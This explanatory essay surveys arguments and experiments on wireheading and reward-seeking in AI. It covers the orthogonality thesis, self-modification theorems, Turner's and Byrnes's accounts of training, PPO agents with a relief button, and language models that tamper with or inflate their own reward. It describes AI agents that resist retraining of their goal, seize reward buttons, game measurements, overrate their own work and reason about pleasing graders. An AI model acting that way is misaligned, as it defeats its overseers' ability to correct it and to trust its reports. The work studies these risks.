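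MacAskill considers the reply that variety matters only because it prevents boredom and helps people learn. He answers that most people, offered an extremely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one, even if they could never get bored. A committed hedonist could say that the intuition he appeals to is just another habit from ordinary life.

Under MacAskill's alternative, the Saturation View, each further experience of the same kind adds less value. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, a world with only one kind can never be worth more than 6, however many times that experience is repeated, while a varied world can approach 9. An agent with this goal would still want to spread, but its last million computers would add very little value, so it would be less willing to risk everything for them. MacAskill calls his paper a first stab and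 admits that he chose some of the view's structure to get attractive results.

Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium fills the accessible universe except for a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. Pearce proposes much the same, and expects that most people wouldn't mind what happened to distant rock.

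Häggström objects to Bostrom's claim that sparing the Milky Way is consistent with placing great weight on morality. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so pleasure elsewhere can't justify it. It might leave 10²⁴ flourishing beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which on a hedonistic view would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference. His objection works if value simply adds up. It largely fails on the Saturation View, because one more galaxy of hedonium would add almost nothing to a hundred billion others, while a galaxy of varied lives would add something new.

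A bliss-maximiser that simply added up pleasure, no matter whose it was, might spare the Milky Way to protect its plans, but not for our sake. Giving up one galaxy in a hundred billion would be worthwhile if fighting over it carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing all the rest. Once people no longer posed that much of a risk, the agent would have no reason to leave the galaxy alone.

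## Would greater intelligence lead the agent to give up such a goal?

An agent would have to be extremely clever to fill galaxies with bliss. The *orthogonality thesis* is the main reason to doubt that such intelligence would lead it to see the project as pointless, even though people sometimes grow out of chasing pleasure.

### What the thesis claims

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. One of his examples is an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis would also allow a highly intelligent agent that only wants a high number in a register.

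Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He leaves open whether an intelligent agent would also be rational in some richer sense. His example, borrowed from Derek Parfit, is a hedonist who cares about his future pleasures and pains as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

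"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to represent a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A bliss-maximiser whose idea of bliss was an empty mind might also lose its intelligence, unless it left another program to do its thinking.

"In principle" means that such agents are logically possible, which doesn't tell us how many of them people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for treating this modest claim as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom also thinks an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, and a high score is about as simple as a goal can be. But that is a separate guess about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the guess were wrong.

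The thesis does block the inference that an agent would stop once it understood that its bliss is pointless. Suppose the kitchen robot becomes clever enough to work out exactly why its owner gave it points. It knows that he wanted a clean floor and that he finds a robot with a covered sensor ridiculous. This helps it predict when he will come to lift the cover, but it doesn't make the robot want a clean floor. Similarly, people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children rarely give up contraception.

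The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. His view would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

### Would every clever agent end up wireheading?

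Some people predict nearly the opposite, that clever agents would all end up pursuing bliss. Whatever its goal, an agent needs some internal measure of how well it is doing, and an agent able to change itself could raise that measure instead of pursuing the goal. Yampolskiy calls the result "counterfeit utility". If every clever agent did this, intelligence and goals couldn't vary independently for long, because all clever agents would end up with the same goal.

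He finds many examples of counterfeit utility among humans, who forge banknotes, hack into school computers to change their grades and pay for flattering reviews of their own products. But these people are mostly deceiving someone else to get something they really want. A forger wants what money buys, and forged notes will buy it if nobody notices. The forger wouldn't write extra zeros on his own bank statement, because that wouldn't buy him anything.

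Omohundro gives essentially this answer for machines. He expects almost all advanced systems to protect both their *utility function*, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and whatever measures their success. One of his examples is a chess robot whose goal is to win games and which keeps a count of its wins. The robot could raise the count directly but has no reason to, because it predicts the results of its actions before it chooses, and it predicts that raising the count won't win any games. It has a reason to keep the count accurate, since a wrong count could mislead it. His other chess robot would make the same prediction but still raise the count, because its goal is the count itself.

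The difference lies in what each agent wants, not in how intelligent it is. Suppose two equally intelligent agents each run a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day and has a counter for the total. One agent wants paperclips, and the other wants a high reading on the counter. Each could instead set the counter to a trillion and close the factory, or rewrite its own goal so that every outcome counts as perfect, and then do nothing.

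| Choice | Paperclips made in a year | Counter reading after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| Set the counter and close the factory | 0 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Rewrite its goal and do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two agents agree about every number in the table, but the one that wants paperclips runs the factory and the one that wants a high reading sets the counter. Neither changes its goal to one that any outcome would satisfy, because doing so wouldn't make paperclips or raise the reading. The reasoning that keeps the paperclip agent from wireheading therefore keeps a wirehead from adopting a different goal.

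### Judging a change by the goal you have now

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics. In one of their models, an agent chooses at each step what to do in the world and also which utility function it will have at the next step. They compare agents that value the future in different ways:

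- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but doesn't take into account that changing the function will change how it behaves.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and does take this into account.

Suppose a robot values clean floors and expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it keeps that goal. If it switches to a utility function that gives 1 to every outcome, it will stop bothering to clean, and the floor will be worth only 0.1 per step by the old standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot expects these totals from the next step onwards:

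| Type of agent | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching is always optimal for the hedonistic agent, because no plan can give it a higher total. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may switch or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent may still alter itself, but only in ways that leave its behaviour just as good by its original standard. This holds even if the agent breaks ties between plans arbitrarily, whereas an earlier theorem showed only that at least one of the best plans involves no self-modification.

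An agent can therefore keep its goal safe from its own changes only if it foresees what a change to itself would do and judges the result by the utility function it has now. The proof assumes that the agent knows the effect of every change it could make. A real agent would have to learn these effects, perhaps by making a change that it couldn't undo.

Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too stupid to manage it or because they are clever enough to see that it would defeat their current goals. The argument, which he calls speculative, leaves a risky stage in between, when an agent can alter itself but can't yet predict the effects. Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules and ended up "dead" by morning, is an example of an agent at this stage.

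The theorem also has an important exception for wireheading. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command sets the agent's utility to 1 whatever happens. A realistic agent wouldn't type it. But the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent would alter the chess program to send high rewards even while it was losing. If its utility function is "the last reward I received", altering the program would increase its utility.

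A realistic reward-maximiser can therefore still be a wirehead, and its goal is more secure than before. If the owner offers to replace its desire for reward with a desire for clean floors, it predicts that its new self would take the cover off the sensor and earn 0.6 per step instead of 1, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance to correction among the drawbacks of realistic agents. (A design proposal called current-reward-function optimisation applies the same way of judging changes to an agent's reward function.)

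### When it would agree to change

A determined agent might still give up its goal as part of a bargain. Bostrom points out that an agent might adopt a new final goal so that others could trust it to keep a promise, or because others cared what its goals were.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an extreme case of an AI giving up its goal. A more powerful AI captures one whose goal is to maximise paperclips, reads its code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If the captive agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The captive rewrites its goal because doing so produces the most paperclips.

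The kitchen robot's owner could instead offer to keep its reward signal at 1 permanently, behind better defences than it could build, if it let him give it a new goal. A reward-maximiser that believed him would have reason to accept, as long as it thought the reward would still be its own after the change. An impersonal bliss-maximiser would care less about who received the bliss, but the owner would have to offer more of it than the agent expected to produce by itself.

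An agent that took such an offer would do so because the bargain served its old goal so well, and it wouldn't have to decide that the goal was pointless.

### Would understanding pleasure make it care about everyone's?

David Pearce argues that intelligence does favour some goals, because pleasure and pain aren't like paperclips. Someone in agony doesn't need a theory to know that it is bad. Pearce thinks that the badness is part of what agony is like, so a mind that didn't grasp it would be missing a fact about the world. A mind that fully understood other people's agony would grasp its badness as directly as they do. Caring only about your own pain would then be a mistake of perspective, like thinking that you stand at the centre of the universe.

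On this view, a superintelligence that understood experience as well as it understood physics would care about all pleasure and pain. Pearce compares it to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Such people would find it hard to be indifferent to an injury they were watching.

Even if Pearce is right, his argument wouldn't stop the agent from spreading. It would turn an agent that maximises its own bliss into one that maximises bliss no matter whose it is, which has more reason to spread. The agent would gain a strong reason not to hurt anyone as it spread, but if only the total of pleasure minus pain counted, enough hedonium could outweigh the harm.

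Bostrom answered this kind of argument in advance. There may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. To manipulate its owner, the robot has to predict what he will do when he is in pain, but it doesn't have to know what his pain is like. Pearce can reply that the robot's understanding would then be incomplete. He may be right, but that might not make the robot any worse at acquiring computers. Pearce also doubts that digital computers could ever have unified experiences like ours. If they can't, a digital AI would never get the understanding that was supposed to make it kind.

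Häggström says that morality would protect us from an agent with a bad goal only if three claims were true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent that discovers it will act on it. He calls this combination a "tall order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If the first claim had an even chance of being true, and each of the others had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight.

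Greater intelligence might not protect us even if it led the agent to discover an objectively true morality. Häggström discusses Bostrom's suggestion that this morality could be hedonistic utilitarianism. An AI that discovered this and acted on it would have strong moral reasons to turn everything, including human brains, into hedonium. People might then be safer with an AI that ignored morality and did what they had designed it to do.

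### Does the thesis use too narrow an idea of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different complaint in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. To escape human control, an AI would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. General intelligence seems to include the ability to think about whether your goals are worth having, since humans do this and sometimes change their goals as a result. If the premises are about different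 kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

On whether an agent with only instrumental intelligence could be dangerous, Müller and Cannon point to game-playing programs, which are already superhuman and threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about electricity or the person across the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game.

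Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would realise the first two things but not the third.

The same point applies to the kitchen robot, which began by thinking about a dirty floor and then worked out that it had a sensor, an owner and a network connection. If it can reason that far beyond its task, it could surely also ask whether a high score is worth having.

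Häggström agrees that the agent could ask whether to keep its goal. To answer, it needs some standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. An agent that wants paperclips will ask whether keeping its goal or changing it would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is usually to keep it.

In discussing the imaginary Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent should find it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. Another example is the claim that killing all humans has negative utility if everything else stays the same. If "utility" means games of Go won, the claim is false, and a clever program will reject it. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program may well agree with the claim but carry on as before, because its only goal is to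 win at Go.

Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this. They want supporters of the argument for AI risk to admit and defend the assumption that no goal is better than any other, if the argument relies on it. Häggström doesn't think he needs such a strong assumption. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, yet discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also admits a weakness in his own case. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip agent couldn't come to see that ecosystems mattered more, he answered that such an agent would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that agents can have final goals that survive reflection, and the two sides disagree partly about that.

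Häggström has the stronger argument on the orthogonality thesis. Humans revise their goals, which shows that some general intelligences do so, but not that all must. One of Müller and Cannon's illustrations also fits his account. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning.

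They make a stronger point when they ask where an AI's willingness to reconsider would end. Häggström relays Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to picture an agent's goal changing as the agent reflects on it, and to ask which goals it could have when it stops changing. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be stable in this way. If every agent wireheads, or every agent discovers morality, only one goal is stable. There might also be just a few stable goals, in which case designers would need to give an AI a starting goal that led to a good one. A pure desire for one's own reward looks stable, since an agent that has it will judge every alternative by how much reward it brings.

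Agents with conflicting goals are harder to predict. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to organise their preferences into a single utility function, partly because others can exploit an agent whose preferences conflict. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that people have conflicting preferences and lose only small amounts as a result, for example by buying extended warranties, so an AI that was similarly hard to exploit would have little reason to change. It might even decide that becoming fully "rational" was too dangerous while it understood itself so poorly. Because such an agent has no single goal by which to judge a change, reflection could lead it into wireheading or out of it, depending on the mix of goals it learned in training.

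## Does training produce agents that want reward?

AIXI wants reward because Hutter defined it that way, and the classic argument for wireheading depends on the assumption that a real agent would want it too. But developers mostly can't write a goal into a program. They reward the program for some behaviour and find out later what it pursues. A robot rewarded with thousands of points for cleaning might want points, want clean floors, or only have a habit of sweeping.

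### Getting reward without wanting it

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally won't want reward above all else. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. To qualify, the kitchen robot would have to choose a dirty floor and full points over a clean floor and no points. A perfect record doesn't show that it would, because points and clean floors have always come together.

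Turner starts from how training works. In the *policy-gradient* methods he has in mind, which include PPO, the program acts and an update then changes its internal settings:

change in settings = learning rate × reward × the direction that makes the action it took more likely

The reward only determines how large the change to the program is, and the program may never receive the reward as input. Suppose a robot can sweep, wait or cover its sensor, and starts with a one in three chance of each. It sweeps and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises its chance of sweeping to 58 per cent and cuts its chance of covering the sensor to 21 per cent. Those figures would be the same even if covering the sensor gave a reward of a million, because the robot hasn't tried it yet.

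A robot that found the sensor cover by chance early in training would soon get into the habit of using it, so Turner advises keeping the reward mechanism out of reach until the agent understands what using it would do. He thinks the agent will usually have goals of its own by then.

He imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is presumably attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so each press strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later, the AI works out that the button changes how it thinks. Pressing the button itself would train it to press the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin, so it leaves the button alone. The realistic agent in the previous section kept its goal for the same reason.

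Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarks that the AI might still want control of the button, to stop anyone using it to change what the AI values. The AI would be protecting its interest in rubbish, but its owner would still lose the button.

### Doesn't training select for wanting reward?

Textbook theorems show that some learning methods end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that the conditions for those theorems don't hold in the real world. If they did, you would eventually travel to the far side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug found there. That would require far too much exploration, and a robot that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

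A looser version of the objection is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so it must favour agents that want reward. Turner answers that training equally favours everything that goes along with reward. Suppose a robot earns a point only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. A robot that wants points, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red things would all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but few people care about that above everything else.

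Training favours neither motive while both lead to the same behaviour, but a loophole can give the desire for reward an advantage. Suppose 1 per cent of an AI's decisions come from wanting reward and 99 per cent from wanting to do the task, and that training, very crudely, multiplies the weight of each motive by the reward it earns. On tasks without a loophole, the proportions stay the same. On a task where honest work earns 0.6 and a loophole earns 1, the weight of the desire for reward rises by a factor of 1.67 relative to the desire to do the task. After nine such tasks, the two weights are about equal. Real training doesn't weight each motive separately, but the example shows why Turner's argument is weakest when developers train an AI on tasks it can cheat at.

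Turner thinks people want reward to some extent, and he expects intelligent trained agents to want it as a weaker, secondary goal. He also grants that training on a wide range of tasks might encourage this, because rewards for solving mazes and for writing sonnets could both strengthen an interest in reward, while each would strengthen only its own skill.

He has since narrowed the argument. In 2023, he added a note limiting it to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. In 2025, he wrote that he had failed to understand what language models would change. He had originally asked why an agent would think about reward early in its training. But a language model has read a great deal about rewards and tests before anyone rewards it, so it may think about reward from the start, and training could then strengthen those thoughts.

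### A program that follows its reward

Even the methods Turner writes about can produce a program that seeks reward, but getting plenty of reward in training doesn't guarantee this. A reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the levers swap after training stops, the network keeps pulling the left one out of habit, though it no longer gives reward.

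After training, a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input can still adapt when the better and worse levers swap. It pulls the wrong lever about five times, gets no reward, and switches to the other. Switching after five failures can be exactly right. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, the worse one 20 per cent, and the chance that they have just swapped is one in a thousand. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so four failures in a row raise the chance of a swap to about 20 per cent, and a fifth raises it to just over 50 per cent.

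A training method that does no planning has therefore produced a program that works out where the reward is. It is harder to say whether the program *wants* reward. Turner's test can't settle this, because pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task. But the example does show that we can't conclude a program won't pursue reward just because the method that trained it doesn't.

### Making an AI want a button pressed

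The AI in Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) learns in a different way. It plans with the learned estimates described earlier, which are known as its *value function*. After acting, it corrects the value V of each situation it was in:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward the AI received, V′ is the value of the situation that followed, γ is the discount factor and α sets how fast the AI learns. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and a press gives a reward of 1. After three presses, the value of seeing someone press the button has risen from 0 to 0.875, and the value of seeing them walk towards it has reached about 0.5. Any plan the AI expects to end in a press now scores well, even if the AI has never tried a similar plan.

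Byrnes argues that a single reward can be enough to create a motive, in reply to the possible objection that game-playing programs need millions of rewards before they play well. For example, you need only one delicious meal at a restaurant to start wanting to go back, and you can then use what you already know to book a table and work out which bus to take.

He doesn't think that an AI would want the button pressed whatever its makers did. He gives conditions:

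- It needs a few real presses. People become addicted to drugs by taking them, and hearing about them isn't enough.
- It has to see the presses, perhaps on video, so that the same visible event always comes just before the reward.
- Any other source of reward, such as one for curiosity, should be much weaker or switched off.
- It should already understand the world fairly well.
- The person should have a record of pressing the button when they said they would.

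Byrnes and Turner both want to keep the button away from the AI until it understands the world, but they expect opposite results. Turner's AI learns to care about rubbish during that time, so it would lose something it values by becoming a button-presser. Byrnes would erase whatever his AI had come to value before the first press of the button, so it would have no other values to weigh against pressing it.

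One reader of Byrnes's post objects that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever AI might remove its own craving. Byrnes answers that addicts have other desires that conflict with the drug. He compares his AI to someone with depression who no longer finds music, friends or anything else appealing. If pressing the button were the one thing that still appealed to that person, no other desire would compete with it. This argument seems right for an AI built to his instructions, but most developers would have no reason to follow them.

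### Is wanting the press the same as wanting reward?

Byrnes distinguishes wanting a reward button pressed from wanting the reward itself. The AI in his example wants someone to press the button, just as a hungry person wants to eat. Pressing the button and eating both lead to reward, but neither the AI nor the hungry person needs to be thinking about reward. Byrnes suspects that the AI wouldn't want reward for its own sake, though he can't rule it out.

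An AI that could write a reward straight into its own memory would do so if it wanted reward, but it might see no point if it wanted button presses, since nobody would have pressed the button. If an AI that wanted presses stole the button instead, it would still be wireheading as defined in the first section, so an agent can wirehead without wanting reward as such.

Planning agents may also avoid a reward they know would be large. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that many people refuse to try an addictive drug. The drug would produce a large reward in the brain, but they decide based on what they value now, which includes not becoming addicts. Some even take medicines that stop alcohol or opioids from being rewarding. An AI that valued clean floors could turn down a perfect score in the same way. This supports Turner's conclusion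 for a type of learner his essay doesn't cover.

Byrnes is not much reassured by this. He was replying to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or heart rate. Under their proposal, an AI told to improve your fitness might earn its reward for steps by strapping your step counter to a paint shaker. It could do this without wanting reward, if it had come to value a high step count.

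Byrnes thinks hiding the button wouldn't solve the problem either. If people read the AI's emails and secretly sent a reward for each good one, the AI would find sending a good email satisfying in itself, and it would have no button to crave. But the reward would depend on what the readers noticed, so he expects the AI to learn to value *seeming* to do the task, and to dislike getting caught more than misbehaving.

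### Cohen's reply to Turner

Michael Cohen's magic-box argument assumed an agent that tries to maximise its reward. When the hosts of the Hear This Idea interview put Turner's objection to him, he suggests first setting aside the word "reward". An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. Cohen calls this observation the reward, and it reaches the agent through physical equipment that the agent could interfere with.

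The network with the two levers is a small example, since it learns what to do from its record of past rewards. Cohen also mentions a chatbot that has learned to aim for words like "perfect, that's great" from its user. It might do better by controlling what its microphone picks up than by being helpful. His argument doesn't apply to a robot with a fixed habit of sweeping, because that robot learns nothing about its goal from what it sees. Cohen thinks agents that never see a reward once in use will be of limited value for some purposes. That is probably true, but developers can still sell them for others.

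He also finds it implausible that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. This claim is less convincing, because an agent that tries very hard to clean floors will earn a lot of reward as long as the reward is for clean floors. Trying to get reward gives it an advantage only if it can get some without cleaning.

Cohen and Turner sometimes describe the same agent in different words. Turner would say that a chess program wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it is convinced that reward comes from winning. Cohen prefers his wording because it draws attention to how strongly biased the program must be if it never considers that its reward might come from something else. He expects this bias to shrink in agents that need to understand cameras and computers.

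Cohen thinks evolution failed to make people care about leaving descendants because it is slow and learns only from what actually happens. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to affect which desires people are born with. A learning program with a good model of the world could imagine a sperm bank, work out which behaviour would do best and adjust in advance. He expects future methods to be much faster at getting rid of agents that don't maximise reward than evolution is at getting rid of people who don't maximise their descendants. This prediction is about algorithms that don't exist yet, and it depends on developers letting the program practise on imagined situations in which tampering would increase its reward.

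### How much disagreement is left?

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the type of learner. Byrnes agrees with Turner that not every AI will want its reward button pressed, but says people could build one that does. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead unless its reward were something like a constant, but he doesn't think real training leads to anything like AIXI.

| How the agent chooses | What it is likely to pursue |
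|---|---|
| By repeating what earned reward in training | Nothing, or whatever its habits happen to bring about |
| By looking at its recent rewards | Whatever those rewards point to, though this may be no different from the task |
| By planning with a learned value function | Events that reliably came just before reward, such as a button press |
| By planning with predictions of the reward itself | Reward |

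The remaining disagreement is mostly about which row very capable AI will belong to. Turner doubts that looking ahead is enough to put an agent in the bottom row. He wouldn't expect even a program that searches through possible moves, as game-playing systems do, to belong there if it uses a trained network to judge the positions it reaches. In the discussion about the levers, another contributor says that AlphaGo, which searches in much this way, does optimise for reward. Go can't settle the matter because a Go program can't be rewarded for a win without winning.

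People are the best existing example of planners trained by reward, and they don't fit into one row either. Some give up their lives for others, and most say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Yet Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. One contributor to the discussion concludes that people pursue reward but are bad at it, so a cleverer mind would pursue it more accurately. Another replies that many very capable people forgo reward when it conflicts with something they care about.

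### Relief on demand

Chase Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the study of PPO agents that added to their own reward, shows how easily tampering can look like a preference for reward. In its main task, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns a reward of nearly 1 for reaching the goal quickly and nothing if it fails.

Metoyer also gave the agents three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little at every step. The agent's total *drive* is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's reward is the amount by which the drive falls, so it is negative when the drive rises.

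This puts a limit on what an agent can gain from relief. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D at the second-last step − D at the end) = D₀ − D at the end

The intermediate terms cancel and the drive can't fall below zero, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 from relief in one attempt. Discounting doesn't raise that limit.

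In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that sets all three needs to zero. The first press can earn the agent the full 0.75. Later presses only recover what it lost as its needs grew again.

A perfect reward-maximiser would press the button and then go to the goal. If the route took 17 steps, the median for the shortest routes in Metoyer's mazes, it would get a reward of about 1.7 before discounting. An agent that stayed and pressed the button for ever would get at most 0.75. In a simplified version of the maze where the needs grew slowly, the ideal agent gained only about 0.012 from having the button.

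The real agents did far worse than that. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the maze, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none did with it.

### Why this isn't a taste for bliss

After discounting, the agents with the button earned about 0.7 per attempt, while the best routes Metoyer checked were worth at least 1.46 on each of 200 mazes. If the agents had been choosing rationally between reward from relief and reward from the task, they would have taken both.

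They also did not seem devoted to the button. An agent that picked at random among its seven actions would press it 14 per cent of the time. In the four main groups of runs, the typical agent pressed it on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, and in two of the groups it did so less often than chance. The agents' choices overall were close to random. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of attempts.

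Of the 80 runs, 79 reached the goal at least once during training, usually quite early. Of those, 77 later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had ever begun to learn the task. The other 70 had reached the goal by accident and hadn't learned from it. Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already gets nearly all the relief it can, and that the steady small rewards from the button then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. He didn't test that explanation.

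Charging the agents for each press made a large difference, as this comparison from the key-and-door maze shows:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the maze, out of 20 | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a charge of 0.1 wouldn't be enough and that only about 3 runs would succeed. With the task reward alone, without needs or a button, agents solved the maze in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs but no button raised that to 20, so the extra reward helped the agents learn, but it did more harm than good once they could supply it themselves.

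Some agents also did poorly without tampering. When their needs grew fast and they had no button, many agents in the key-and-door maze kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need but left the other two unmet. In the runs that Metoyer examined most closely, the agents averaged a negative total reward, though they could have earned a positive one by solving the maze.

These results fit Turner's description of training better than the classic argument. Reward strengthened the behaviour that happened to precede it, and in these mazes that kept the agents from learning which behaviour brought the most reward. The agents wireheaded, but nothing suggests that they had reward as a goal.

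However, this evidence comes from only two simple tasks and one learning method, with almost the same settings throughout. Metoyer never varied the setting that encourages agents to act randomly, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost randomly. He didn't calculate that solving the maze earned more reward until after the experiments, and the calculation assumes the agent can see the whole maze, whereas the agents saw only a patch of 7 by 7 squares. The button was also always within reach, which is unlikely to be true of most real reward mechanisms.

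Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that reinforcement learning locked language models into strategies that earned reward early, before the models had discovered safer ones. In one of those tasks, however, cheating earned more reward than not cheating, so the models weren't missing out on reward as Metoyer's agents were.

### Language models that mark their own work

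Carson Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. The models carried something over from one kind of cheating to another, rather than just repeating a rewarded trick. They might have learned to want reward, but they might equally have learned a general habit of taking shortcuts.

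David Africa and Hans Ting made the opportunity much more obvious. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do simple arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive and summarise news stories in one sentence. They compared three arrangements:

- In the *control* arrangement, the model's reward was an outside score for its answer.
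- In the *honest* arrangement, the model also gave itself a grade, but the outside score still set the reward.
- In the *self-grade* arrangement, the model's own grade was its reward.

The honest arrangement is the important comparison because some models overrate their work even when they have nothing to gain. It used the same instructions as the self-grade arrangement, so the two differed only in how the grade affected the reward.

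When Llama summarised news stories in the self-grade arrangement, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed at about 0.05. In the control arrangement, the outside score was about 0.20. (It measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right.)

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. The incentive therefore added about 0.37, but more than half of the inflation occurred without it. For film reviews, where it is clearer whether an answer is right, inflation was only about 0.20 when the self-grade set the reward.

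Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75 per cent of its sums right, so a model could wirehead and still do the task. Each model received its own grade as reward whether or not its answer was right, so nothing rewarded Mistral for accuracy. Its correct answers may have come from what was left of the arithmetic it already knew.

These models learned to get reward, but the experiment doesn't show that they wanted it. The grade was part of what they wrote, and every high grade led to an update that made high grades more likely, so a program with no idea that it was in training would have learned to do the same. To test whether the models wanted reward, you could tell a trained model that low grades now earn more and see whether it switches at once, as the network with a memory did when the levers swapped, or keeps giving itself high grades out of habit.

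Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if they didn't affect its reward, because it realised that people would use them to decide whether to release it. In that case, removing the link between grade and reward wouldn't be enough to stop it.

### Do the newest models care about their graders?

Larger language models can think about how developers train them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a model a *reward-seeker* if it tries to satisfy the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers during training, instead of behaving as its designers intended. The paper notes that versions of several leading models saved partway through training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would score highly, without being prompted to.

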